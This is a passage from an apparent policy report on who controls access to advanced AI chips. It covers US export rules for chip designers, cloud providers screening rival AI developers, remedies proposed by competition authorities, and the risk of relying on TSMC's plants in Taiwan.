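The change also took power away from the manufacturers. For nearly two years TSMC could clear a Malaysian customer's chip based on its own count. Now it has to wait for officials to vet the customer, and the only decision it can make alone is to refuse.

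Designers in some friendly countries also have a problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, joined group A:5 in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), so by the rule's definition designers based there can apparently be authorized. Israel is finding it easier to buy American chips than to have its own companies' designs made. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 Nvidia chips there by 2030, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

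### Do the controls help the incumbents?

The paperwork is a small burden. BIS expected its April 2026 extension to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, about 19 hours each. Waiting for approval is likely to hurt a small company more, because it may miss its production slot at the foundry while still paying salaries. Large designers on the first list did not have to wait, because BIS put them there without requiring an application.

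The criteria for approval also favour established companies. When it drew up the first list, the committee considered whether a company had "a longstanding history of advanced IC [integrated circuit] purchases", which a new company cannot have, and BIS says it will judge later applicants by the same factors. Washington also used a list of names for the Emirates, where eight American companies and their subsidiaries can receive advanced chips without a licence. Five of the eight (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) or their parents are also on the first list of approved designers.

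But the list does little to protect Nvidia from its current competitors, since AMD, Google, Amazon, Broadcom and the start-up Cerebras were all on it from the beginning. The companies it holds back are small and mostly in countries that have yet to produce a serious competitor, so any protection Nvidia gets is against competitors that might emerge years from now.

When the US government required a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have a reason to fund alternatives.

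Foundries and packagers also risk penalties for what their customers do. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the component found in Huawei's processor. A foundry facing that risk will tend to refuse doubtful customers even when the law allows the sale. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, which used the approved-packager route to handle orders from third countries quickly. Their place on the approved list is now worth less, though they are incumbents too.

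The controls have probably cost Nvidia more sales than they have so far protected from competitors. For countries outside the trusted groups, the more lasting effect may be on who can become a chip designer.

### In-house chips, AMD and large buyers

Nvidia's largest customers limit its commercial power more than any regulator has. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of the chips that Google designs for itself. Amazon built a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, also for Anthropic. A developer that can move some of its work to these chips can credibly threaten to use fewer Nvidia chips when it negotiates with the company.

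AMD had to offer its own shares to win large orders. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as OpenAI takes delivery and AMD's share price reaches set targets. Meta obtained similar terms in February 2026. These deals show how much bargaining power the biggest buyers have when a second supplier wants their business.

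Small buyers get no such offers. They benefit indirectly if competition lowers prices, but those who turn to Google's or Amazon's chips usually depend on a cloud provider instead of a chipmaker.

In-house chips do not limit the power of foundries. TSMC makes most of them too, so each new alternative to Nvidia adds to the queue at the same factories. Each also needs the same approval from the US government. TSMC can make Google's chips without a licence for each design because Alphabet is on the US Bureau of Industry and Security's list of approved chip designers. The bureau can revise, suspend or revoke a listing.

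## Cloud providers that screen the work of rival AI developers

Cloud providers, unlike chipmakers, keep control over their chips while customers use them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose using this control to enforce AI safety rules, with providers checking the developers who rent from them and acting against those who break the rules. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three of the largest providers, also develop AI models, so they would be checking some of their competitors.

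### The four roles

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As securers, they protect a developer's models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether customers' reports to the government match their actual chip use. As enforcers, they restrict or end a customer's access. Heim and colleagues compare providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments.

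The customer checks in President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked, applied only to foreign customers. The checks in the November 2026 export rule concern ownership rather than safety. Heim and colleagues would also cover American developers. Under their scheme, providers could refuse compute for a very large training run until the developer had notified the government or obtained its approval. This would need new legislation, and they present it as a starting point for debate rather than a finished policy.

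Only customers with enough compute to train or run the most advanced models would face scrutiny. The provider's own AI teams would also count as customers, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its work internal.

### What a provider can see

A provider's bills already show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives the most computation the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At the same utilisation, the H100's rated speed implies about 38,000 chips. Very few customers rent that many chips by either estimate.

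Providers can also measure power use, traffic between servers and, in some cases, how busy each chip is. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet. Six companies told the researchers that providers often already collect such measurements to keep their systems working.

These measurements do not show the customer's code or training data, which model is running, or whether the developer carried out a safety test. A provider could find out by opening the customer's files, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable. They see some promise in confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove one fact about its work and keep the rest secret. Nobody has fully tested this on commercial AI training.

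Classifying a workload from the outside also produces mistakes. In one research project, software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but conditions were more uniform than in a commercial data centre. Suppose a provider's software is right 95 per cent of the time and examines 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that developers must report by law. It will flag 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the other 980. More than 70 per cent of its flags will be false, so the provider's staff will have to decide which ones to pursue and whose explanation to believe.

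A provider that finds a breach could only report it to the regulator. It could also stop the suspicious job, reduce the number of chips the customer can use, impose a fine or close the account. Heim and colleagues suggest that it might limit a customer's compute during an investigation. They also think providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. The provider would then set the rules, judge whether customers had broken them and impose the penalties.

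### Partners, rivals and the same chips

The paper deals mainly with the risk that a provider will be too lenient. When a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, both gain from fast progress, and Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". For such cases, they recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly limits on the partnerships.

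A provider could also be too strict with a competitor. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, since the rules would apply only to large providers and to customers running jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests that ordinary businesses would notice little. It is less reassuring for AI developers, because the customers who spend that much on AI training are the ones most likely to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The narrow scope protects other customers' privacy, but it also means that providers would mostly be examining their rivals and partners.

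The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment in them at more than $20 billion by January 2025. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes how the providers received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue and, in some cases, exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

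One cloud provider learned the weekly revenue trends of an AI developer it partnered with, and at least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A provider therefore may not need safety screening to learn what a partner is doing. Mandatory screening would matter more for developers that have avoided partnerships with cloud providers, since it could give the provider information they had chosen not to share.

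### When delaying a rival pays

A provider that holds up a competitor loses rent but may sell more of its own AI products. The delay pays when

d × p × V > (1 − r) × M

Here V is the revenue the rival loses, d is the share of it that goes to the provider's products, and p is the provider's profit margin on those products. M is the rental profit from the suspended chips, and r is the fraction of them that the provider can rent to someone else.

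Suppose a developer pays $100 million a month for chips, of which $40 million is profit for the provider. The provider's safety team notices an odd pattern in the developer's usage and suspends a training run for two months while it investigates. The new model comes out two months late, and customers who would have spent $300 million on it buy something else. A quarter of that money goes to the provider's own AI products, on which it makes 60 per cent:

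Gain = 0.25 × 0.6 × $300 million = $45 million

If the chips stand idle and the developer does not pay for them, the provider loses two months of rental profit, or $80 million, which is more than it gains from the delay. If chips are scarce and the provider quickly rents out 70 per cent of them, it loses only $24 million, and the delay is profitable. The table starts with the case where chips are scarce and adds one fact at a time.

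| Situation | Provider's gain | Provider's loss | Does delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stand idle | $45m | $80m | No |
| Provider re-lets 70% of the chips | $45m | $24m | Yes |
| Also a 10% chance that the developer leaves two years early | $45m | $53m | No |
| Or the provider owns 15% of the developer | $45m | $51m | No |
| Or the developer moves the job elsewhere in half a month | $11m | $24m | No |

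The numbers are invented to illustrate what to look for. A scarcity of chips strengthens the incentive, and there is evidence of scarcity. The FTC found that one provider wrote in a 2023 internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted.

Concern for its reputation discourages a provider from delaying a rival's work if other customers would find out. A developer with years left on its contract can punish the provider by not renewing, and a provider with many AI customers has to consider how the others will react. But outsiders can't easily judge whether a suspension on safety grounds is justified, and the developer may not want to publicise it.

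Long contracts protect a developer only if payment stops during a suspension or the provider has to compensate it. If the developer must keep paying for chips it cannot use, the provider loses no revenue by prolonging the suspension. Safety laws could also weaken this protection. American banks are immune from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they file, because they would otherwise file fewer. If cloud providers received similar immunity that also covered suspensions, a rival developer could not claim damages for a suspension that turned out to be groundless.

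A cloud provider loses most of its incentive to use screening against a rival developer if that developer has several suppliers and can actually move between them. Moving can be slow, and OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have several suppliers, but a start-up that has built everything around one provider's chips is in a weaker position.

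A provider that invests in a developer has less reason to delay that developer's work and more reason to delay the work of its rivals. In the example, a provider with a 15 per cent stake bears $27 million of the developer's lost profit, if the developer would also have made 60 per cent on the sales. That is enough to make delay unprofitable. But if the provider delays a developer in which it owns nothing, it gains both from its own products and from customers who switch to its partner. If 40 per cent of the lost sales go to the partner, the provider's stake earns it another $10.8 million. FTC staff wrote that a provider "might consider limiting" compute for developers other than its partner, but they did not report a case in which one had.

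### Findings of the competition authorities

The FTC report, published in the last days of the Biden administration, did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and it included a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an article by the American law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the report's significance under President Trump uncertain.

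The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that competition in cloud services was not working well. According to the summary of its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft each supplied 30 to 40 per cent of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Less than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year, partly because of charges for moving data and incompatible systems.

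Amazon and Google need Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, to serve many of their cloud customers. The CMA found that they sometimes paid Microsoft more for it than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers, and that this weakened them as competitors. This resembles the conflict over screening because Microsoft supplied its rivals with an input they needed on worse terms, but the input was software, and the disadvantage came from prices and licences instead of safety checks. The CMA also concluded that AI had yet to change competition in cloud services much, and that only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, were renting AI chips.

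The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would have let the CMA impose rules on how they treat customers. On 31 March 2026 the board decided not to prioritise the strategic market status investigations (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). It relied instead on voluntary changes to data charges and compatibility, which it would review after six months. The decision prompted debate about whether the regulator was doing enough (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026).

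In October 2026 the CMA said the two companies were taking "material steps" on cloud services. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which would allow the regulator to act on the licensing problem. Verdict's *CMA launches probe into Microsoft business software ecosystem* gives February 2027 as the target for a final decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened three cloud investigations under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large digital platforms. Two examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" and take on extra duties, even though they fall outside the act's usual numerical criteria. The Commission aimed to finish these within twelve months. The third, for which it allowed eighteen months, examines whether the act suits cloud computing. A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges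 for switching cloud provider from 12 January 2027. That should make it easier for a developer to leave a provider that treats it badly, but the ban doesn't address the difficulty of moving software written for one provider's chips.

### Refusals of service so far

Cloud and AI companies have already cut off customers for several reasons. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, claiming that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, a larger customer. Amazon said it did not host Twitter's feed and so had nothing comparable to suspend. A federal judge found little evidence for Parler's claim and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month.

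In August 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed the matter and in September disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not looked at the customer's content but had used its own business records, including data on how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The episode supports Heim and colleagues' claim that a provider can learn something useful without reading a customer's files, though journalists supplied the lead. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon, which is consistent with the earlier discussion of alternatives.

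In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and that it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case is disputed, and it remains unclear who decided to disconnect him. Email is not compute, so the case is only an analogy, but it illustrates how a government's sanctions can affect a customer through an American provider.

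In August 2026 OpenAI said that it intended to end its supply of models to Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, whose AI business develops the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of models to another coding tool, Windsurf, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Both cases concern access to models rather than chips.

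| Case | What the company restricted | Compute? | Competitor involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Web hosting | Yes, but not AI chips | Only by Parler's account, to help Twitter |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | Cloud storage and AI services | Yes | No |
| Microsoft and the ICC prosecutor, 2025 (disputed) | Email | No, analogy only | No |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | AI models | No, analogy only | Yes |

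No cloud provider refused compute to a competing AI developer in any of these cases, and there is no publicly documented case of a provider using a safety check to hold back a rival. This is weak reassurance, because no law yet requires providers to screen AI training for safety, the contracts are mostly confidential, and a biased investigation could look much like a careful one.

### How well the remedies would work

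An information barrier between the provider's screening staff and the teams that build and sell its AI products would make it harder to pass a rival's training schedule to people who could use it. But senior managers would still oversee both groups and know which customers were competitors. The barrier would also do little to protect partners that already share their finances and technical plans under contract.

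An independent screener would receive the usage data and decide which alarms to pursue, and the provider would carry out the screener's decisions. The provider could then no longer choose whom to suspect. The screener would still depend on the provider for the data, but customers could check that data against their own records, and confidential computing might one day let a developer prove facts directly to the screener. However, another organisation would gain power over access to compute and hold commercially valuable information that spies and thieves would want. If the screener were a government agency, gatekeeping power would move from the provider to the state.

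A duty of equal treatment would require a provider to apply the same thresholds and waiting times to its own teams, its partners and its rivals. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) points to earlier non-discrimination policies for companies that controlled critical infrastructure. Breaches would be hard to prove if a provider investigated only five or six developers a year, because an auditor couldn't easily tell bias from chance. They would be easier to spot if the law set the thresholds and providers had to report every suspension, including those of their own projects. Even then, a provider short of chips could favour its own teams and blame its rivals' delays on limited capacity.

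Heim and colleagues mention an appeal process but do not set a time limit, which matters most in the example above. A two-month appeal comes too late for a developer that has already missed its launch. If a suspension instead ended after five days unless a regulator confirmed it, the provider would gain under $4 million from the delay but lose nearly $7 million in rental profit, because it would struggle to rent the chips to anyone else for so short a period. But a dangerous training run could then resume because an overworked regulator missed the deadline. Longer limits for the largest runs would reduce this risk but give providers more room to delay rivals.

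Structural separation, which would bar cloud providers from developing AI models or owning developers, is the only one of these remedies that would remove the incentive. It would also be the most disruptive. Google designs its chips and models together, and the FTC found that cloud providers were by far the largest sources of money and compute for the developers it studied. Separated developers would need other investors, and some might build their own data centres, where no independent provider would monitor them. Separation would have made no difference to Parler or the Israeli unit, because neither was competing with its provider.

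An independent screener with a short deadline would provide much of the same protection at a lower cost, as long as the law also covered the providers' own models. If providers instead wrote and enforced their own safety terms, a company that may profit from stopping a rival's training run would decide whether it could proceed.

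## Taiwan and TSMC as a single exposed source

Governments and companies decide who gets advanced chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. The island is about 80 miles from China, which claims it as its territory. If production there stopped, every customer would lose supply at once, and the companies and governments that control access elsewhere in the supply chain would have few new chips to allocate.

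### Why leading-edge production stays in Taiwan

A leading-edge plant needs many engineers who can find out why a process produces faulty chips and fix it. Few people in the United States with that training choose this work. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of TSMC, found that only 17 per cent of his former doctoral students work for companies that make chips (The Business Times, *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling*). Managing staff abroad is also difficult, and TSMC's co-COO, Y.J. Mii, has described a gap in talent management (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

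The plants also depend on suppliers that have grown up around them over decades. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that it would be "impossible" to move 40 per cent of the island's chip capacity to the United States, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). She was answering US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wants 40 per cent of leading-edge manufacturing in the United States before the Trump administration leaves office. His goal differs from moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity, because the US share could in principle reach 40 per cent through new plants, without any Taiwanese plant closing.

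Packaging also ties US chip production to Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, made this point in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) and expected the United States to rely on Taiwanese manufacturing for many years.

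Industry executives say American-made chips cost over 25 per cent more, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Quality seems to be less of a problem than cost. Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution says in Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026) that the Arizona plants are profitable and that their yields (the share of chips that work) match those in Taiwan. He also warns that Taiwan's chip industry is growing faster than its supply of engineers, which gives TSMC a reason of its own to expand abroad.

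### What has moved to Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix in 2020. In July 2026 it pledged another $100 billion, bringing its planned investment to $265 billion for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. President Trump attended the ground-breaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026. TSMC has not given a construction timetable for the extra $100 billion and says the pace will depend on demand, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. The company expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion worldwide in 2026, so the $265 billion equals a little over four years of spending at that rate.

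The dates for each process generation are more informative than the total. Chipmakers name these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. "A14" would be a 1.4-nanometre generation.

| Plant | Process | Volume production there | Volume production in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4-nanometre | Late 2024 | 2022 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometre | Second half of 2027 | End of 2022 |
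| Kumamoto, Japan, second plant | 3-nanometre | 2028 | End of 2022 |
| Arizona, new southern campus | A14 on the roadmap | No public date | Planned for 2028 |

GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes the plans for the second plant and the new campus. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that production at the second plant is expected to start in the third quarter of 2027. Arizona was a little over two years behind Taiwan in making 4-nanometre chips and will be at least four and a half years behind in making 3-nanometre chips.

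Trump has said that the United States could have half of the chip market by the time he leaves office. Taiwan's economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks American capacity is unlikely to match Taiwan's. TSMC has announced 16 new chip and packaging plants for Taiwan, and Kung said of the number in the United States that "it won't be that many", according to EdexLive's *Semiconductor career paths hinge on Taiwan-US production balance*. Plant counts are a crude measure because plants differ in size, and Kung has a political interest in reassuring Taiwanese voters. But an estimate from before the July pledge supports his view. Projects then under way would raise American capacity by about half by 2030 but leave it at only about 10 per cent of world output, according to Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. That figure covers chips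 of all kinds, and the American share of leading-edge chips could be higher.

### Taiwan's rule on the newest processes

Taiwan's government limits what TSMC may build abroad. In March 2025 it was applying an "N-1" rule to TSMC's American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). That rule let TSMC take abroad only the generation before its newest. The government has since tightened it to "N-2", which allows only processes two generations behind the best in Taiwan, as Taiwan News reports. If TSMC developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process in Taiwan, it could use nothing more advanced than the 1.6-nanometre process overseas, according to an official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

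The rule leaves officials some discretion because they decide what counts as a generation. TSMC expected to have two flagship processes from late 2026, a 2-nanometre one for phones and PCs and the 1.6-nanometre A16 for data centres. Production of 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2027 would be two generations behind if officials count A16 as a separate generation, but only one behind if they count it as a variant of the 2-nanometre process.

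An amended law also lets Taiwan's government reject or cancel an overseas investment that would compromise national security or damage the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. TSMC already needs permission to change its plans. In 2024 the economics ministry authorised its second Kumamoto plant for chips of 6 to 12 nanometres. TSMC needed a new approval to make 3-nanometre chips there instead, and the ministry gave it in March 2026, according to *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026).

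So far the rule has probably mattered less than TSMC's own schedule, because the company has moved new processes abroad more slowly than the rule requires. The rule could start to constrain TSMC if the company wanted to begin A14 production in Arizona soon after Taiwan.

### Blockade or war

Bloomberg Economics has modelled both a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China. It estimates that losing Taiwan's output would remove 62 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) and 31 per cent of capacity for older ones. The share of AI chips lost would be larger, since TSMC makes almost all of them.

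The model treats a chip as a "golden screw", the supply-chain term for a part without which a factory cannot finish the product. A phone maker that lacks processors cannot make up for them with more screens. In the blockade scenario, output of high-end electronics therefore falls by 60 per cent, nearly as much as the chip supply, and output of cars and household appliances falls by 30 per cent. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32 per cent of the world's older capacity, and high-end electronics output outside China falls by 75 per cent.

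Adding the effects of lost trade and falling financial markets to these losses, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output (吳, 2026, *若台海開戰「全球恐蒸發10.6兆美元」 彭博報告揭各國逃不掉*). China's output would fall by 11 per cent, the United States' by 6.6 per cent and South Korea's by 23 per cent. Four months later, Bloomberg put the fall in world output at over 8 per cent (TechNews, 2026, *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元*). The difference gives some idea of how much these figures depend on assumptions.

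A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 per cent and China's by 16 per cent. The industry was seeking subsidies for American plants at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade without sanctions or military escalation would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Industries that use chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. Activity at risk and lost revenue are broader measures than lost output, so they can't be added to Bloomberg's total.

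### Loss of energy or materials

Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy. Natural gas, which arrives by tanker, generated over 40 per cent of its electricity in 2024, and the island stores only enough for about eleven days. China could therefore halt chip production by turning tankers back, without attacking the plants. In war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) for a 2025 study, a blockaded Taiwan ran out of gas after about ten days and coal after about seven weeks. The government could ration electricity in favour of chipmakers, but TSMC alone used about 8 per cent of the island's supply in 2023, and suppliers and waterworks need power too.

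Even a short power cut can be expensive, because it spoils wafers partway through hundreds of production steps. After a winter storm shut Samsung's Texas plant in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal, and Samsung put the loss at 71,000 wafers, worth roughly $270 million to $360 million. A similar stoppage at several of TSMC's largest plants at once would cost far more, because their chips are much more valuable.

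Chipmakers can usually survive a shortage of materials for longer. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers, until its two main producers stopped work after Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers kept producing by using stocks and other suppliers. Faulty materials can do damage more quickly. In 2019 a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that takes the circuit pattern, cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue in one quarter, though the company expected to recover most of it in the next.

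### Earthquakes

Taiwan sits on the boundary of two tectonic plates. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off its east coast in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. It estimated its loss after insurance at NT$3 billion (about $90 million). A weaker earthquake in January 2025 was closer to its plants around Tainan and cost more, NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), which was less than 1 per cent of TSMC's revenue for the quarter.

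These losses are small because the plants survived. A strong earthquake beneath Tainan or Hsinchu might break lithography machines that ASML needs many months to replace, and the 2024 and 2025 figures do not show how bad that would be. But ports would probably reopen, foreign engineers could fly in, and no government would try to block repairs. An earthquake would therefore probably halt production for less time than a war would, and it would leave the customers' own economies largely intact.

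### Who gains from a three-month halt

Suppose a disaster stops TSMC's plants in Taiwan for three months and ruins the wafers inside them. For simplicity, assume that no other plant fills the gap and nobody has spare chips in stock. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a plant, so the first new chips appear about six months after the halt began.

Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppliers were shipping about 4.5 million a quarter, so they would normally add about 9 million in six months. The table uses an invented split of orders to compare an established cloud provider, a new cloud company and everybody else.

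| Owner | Chips at the start | On order for the six months | Share without the halt | Share with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established provider | 5 million | 1.35 million | 21.9% | 25% |
| New cloud company | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Everybody else | 14.9 million | 7.25 million | 76.4% | 74.5% |

The established provider also misses its delivery, but it keeps market share it would otherwise have lost to faster-growing rivals, and its existing chips become more valuable. If rental prices rise by $1 per chip-hour and it rents out a million chips at the new rate, it collects about $4.4 billion more over the six months. The new company has a fifth of the capacity it planned for and may still owe interest on loans for the rest.

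If TSMC's supply were cut off, an AI developer in a dispute with its cloud provider could not buy its own chips or move to a new provider. Because chips would be so scarce, the provider would also lose less by holding up a rival's training run. Nvidia would decide who got the remaining finished chips, but would soon run out.

If there were no chips to export, export licences would give governments no leverage, and authority over data centres and cloud companies would matter more. This would favour the United States, where the largest owners of data centres are based. A country that had planned to install its first large cluster that year would have to rent computing power from them.

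In a war over Taiwan, cloud providers would gain only relative to others, because they would own scarce machines while their customers went bankrupt and share prices collapsed. An earthquake that left demand for AI unchanged might make owners of chips better off in absolute terms.

### TSMC, Taipei, Washington and Beijing

TSMC bargains with its knowledge of how to run its plants. Elon Musk, who wants to build a chip complex called Terafab, said that TSMC might sublease part of it but would not run it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that any TSMC plant there "has got to be run by TSMC", according to Asianet Newsable. The company has also told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion plant in the state.

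TSMC cannot choose its customers freely. By the day after the US rule of 19 November 2026 took effect, it had suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips and was generally limiting the affected customers to older technology, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus* specifies 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre processes and quotes the company's statement that it will comply with the rules where they apply. Washington has this influence because the plants use American equipment. Jacobs describes how American officials also threatened higher tariffs to make Taipei encourage more investment in the United States.

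The Taiwanese government's influence over TSMC is strongest in deciding where the company runs its newest processes. It cannot make TSMC serve a customer that the United States has barred, at least while TSMC's plants depend on American machines and parts.

Beijing can threaten to stop production but would struggle to take it over. Plants under Chinese control would still need parts and servicing from ASML and American toolmakers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. A blockade would also hurt China. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, including a third of the country's imports, according to a CSIS study summarised in Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Even without an attack, the threat is part of the reason governments subsidise plants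 in Arizona and customers pay extra for chips made there.

Each plant that TSMC opens in Arizona reduces the danger of a halt in production and shifts some gatekeeping power from Taiwan to the United States, although TSMC remains the supplier. Beijing could not blockade the plant, Taipei would have less control over it once it was running, and the US government could give it direct orders.

### Taiwan's plan to criminalise chip smuggling

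Taiwan has long left control of AI chip exports largely to the United States. Its first AI chip smuggling case came in May 2026, when prosecutors sought to detain three people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China in Super Micro servers. The prosecutors alleged forgery because the export itself was not a crime under Taiwanese law. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) notes that Taipei had been reluctant to match the American restrictions.

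In an interview on 12 October 2026, Kung said that the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make it a crime under the Foreign Trade Act to send them to China without permission. He gave no start date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The prison term is the more serious deterrent, since the fine is trivial compared with the value of the goods, which is $2.5 billion in one American prosecution over servers.

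Kung said some controls would correspond to American ones because of commitments Taiwan made in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States, which lowered the American tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Taipei would gain its own licensing power and could in principle use it differently from Washington. But it adopted the policy partly in exchange for lower tariffs, so, like the Netherlands, it has limited freedom to depart from the American list. Taiwan has acted independently at times, and Beijing condemned it in 2025 for restricting exports to Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC.

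### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry protects the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". The argument is that China would hesitate to attack plants whose chips its own economy needs, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

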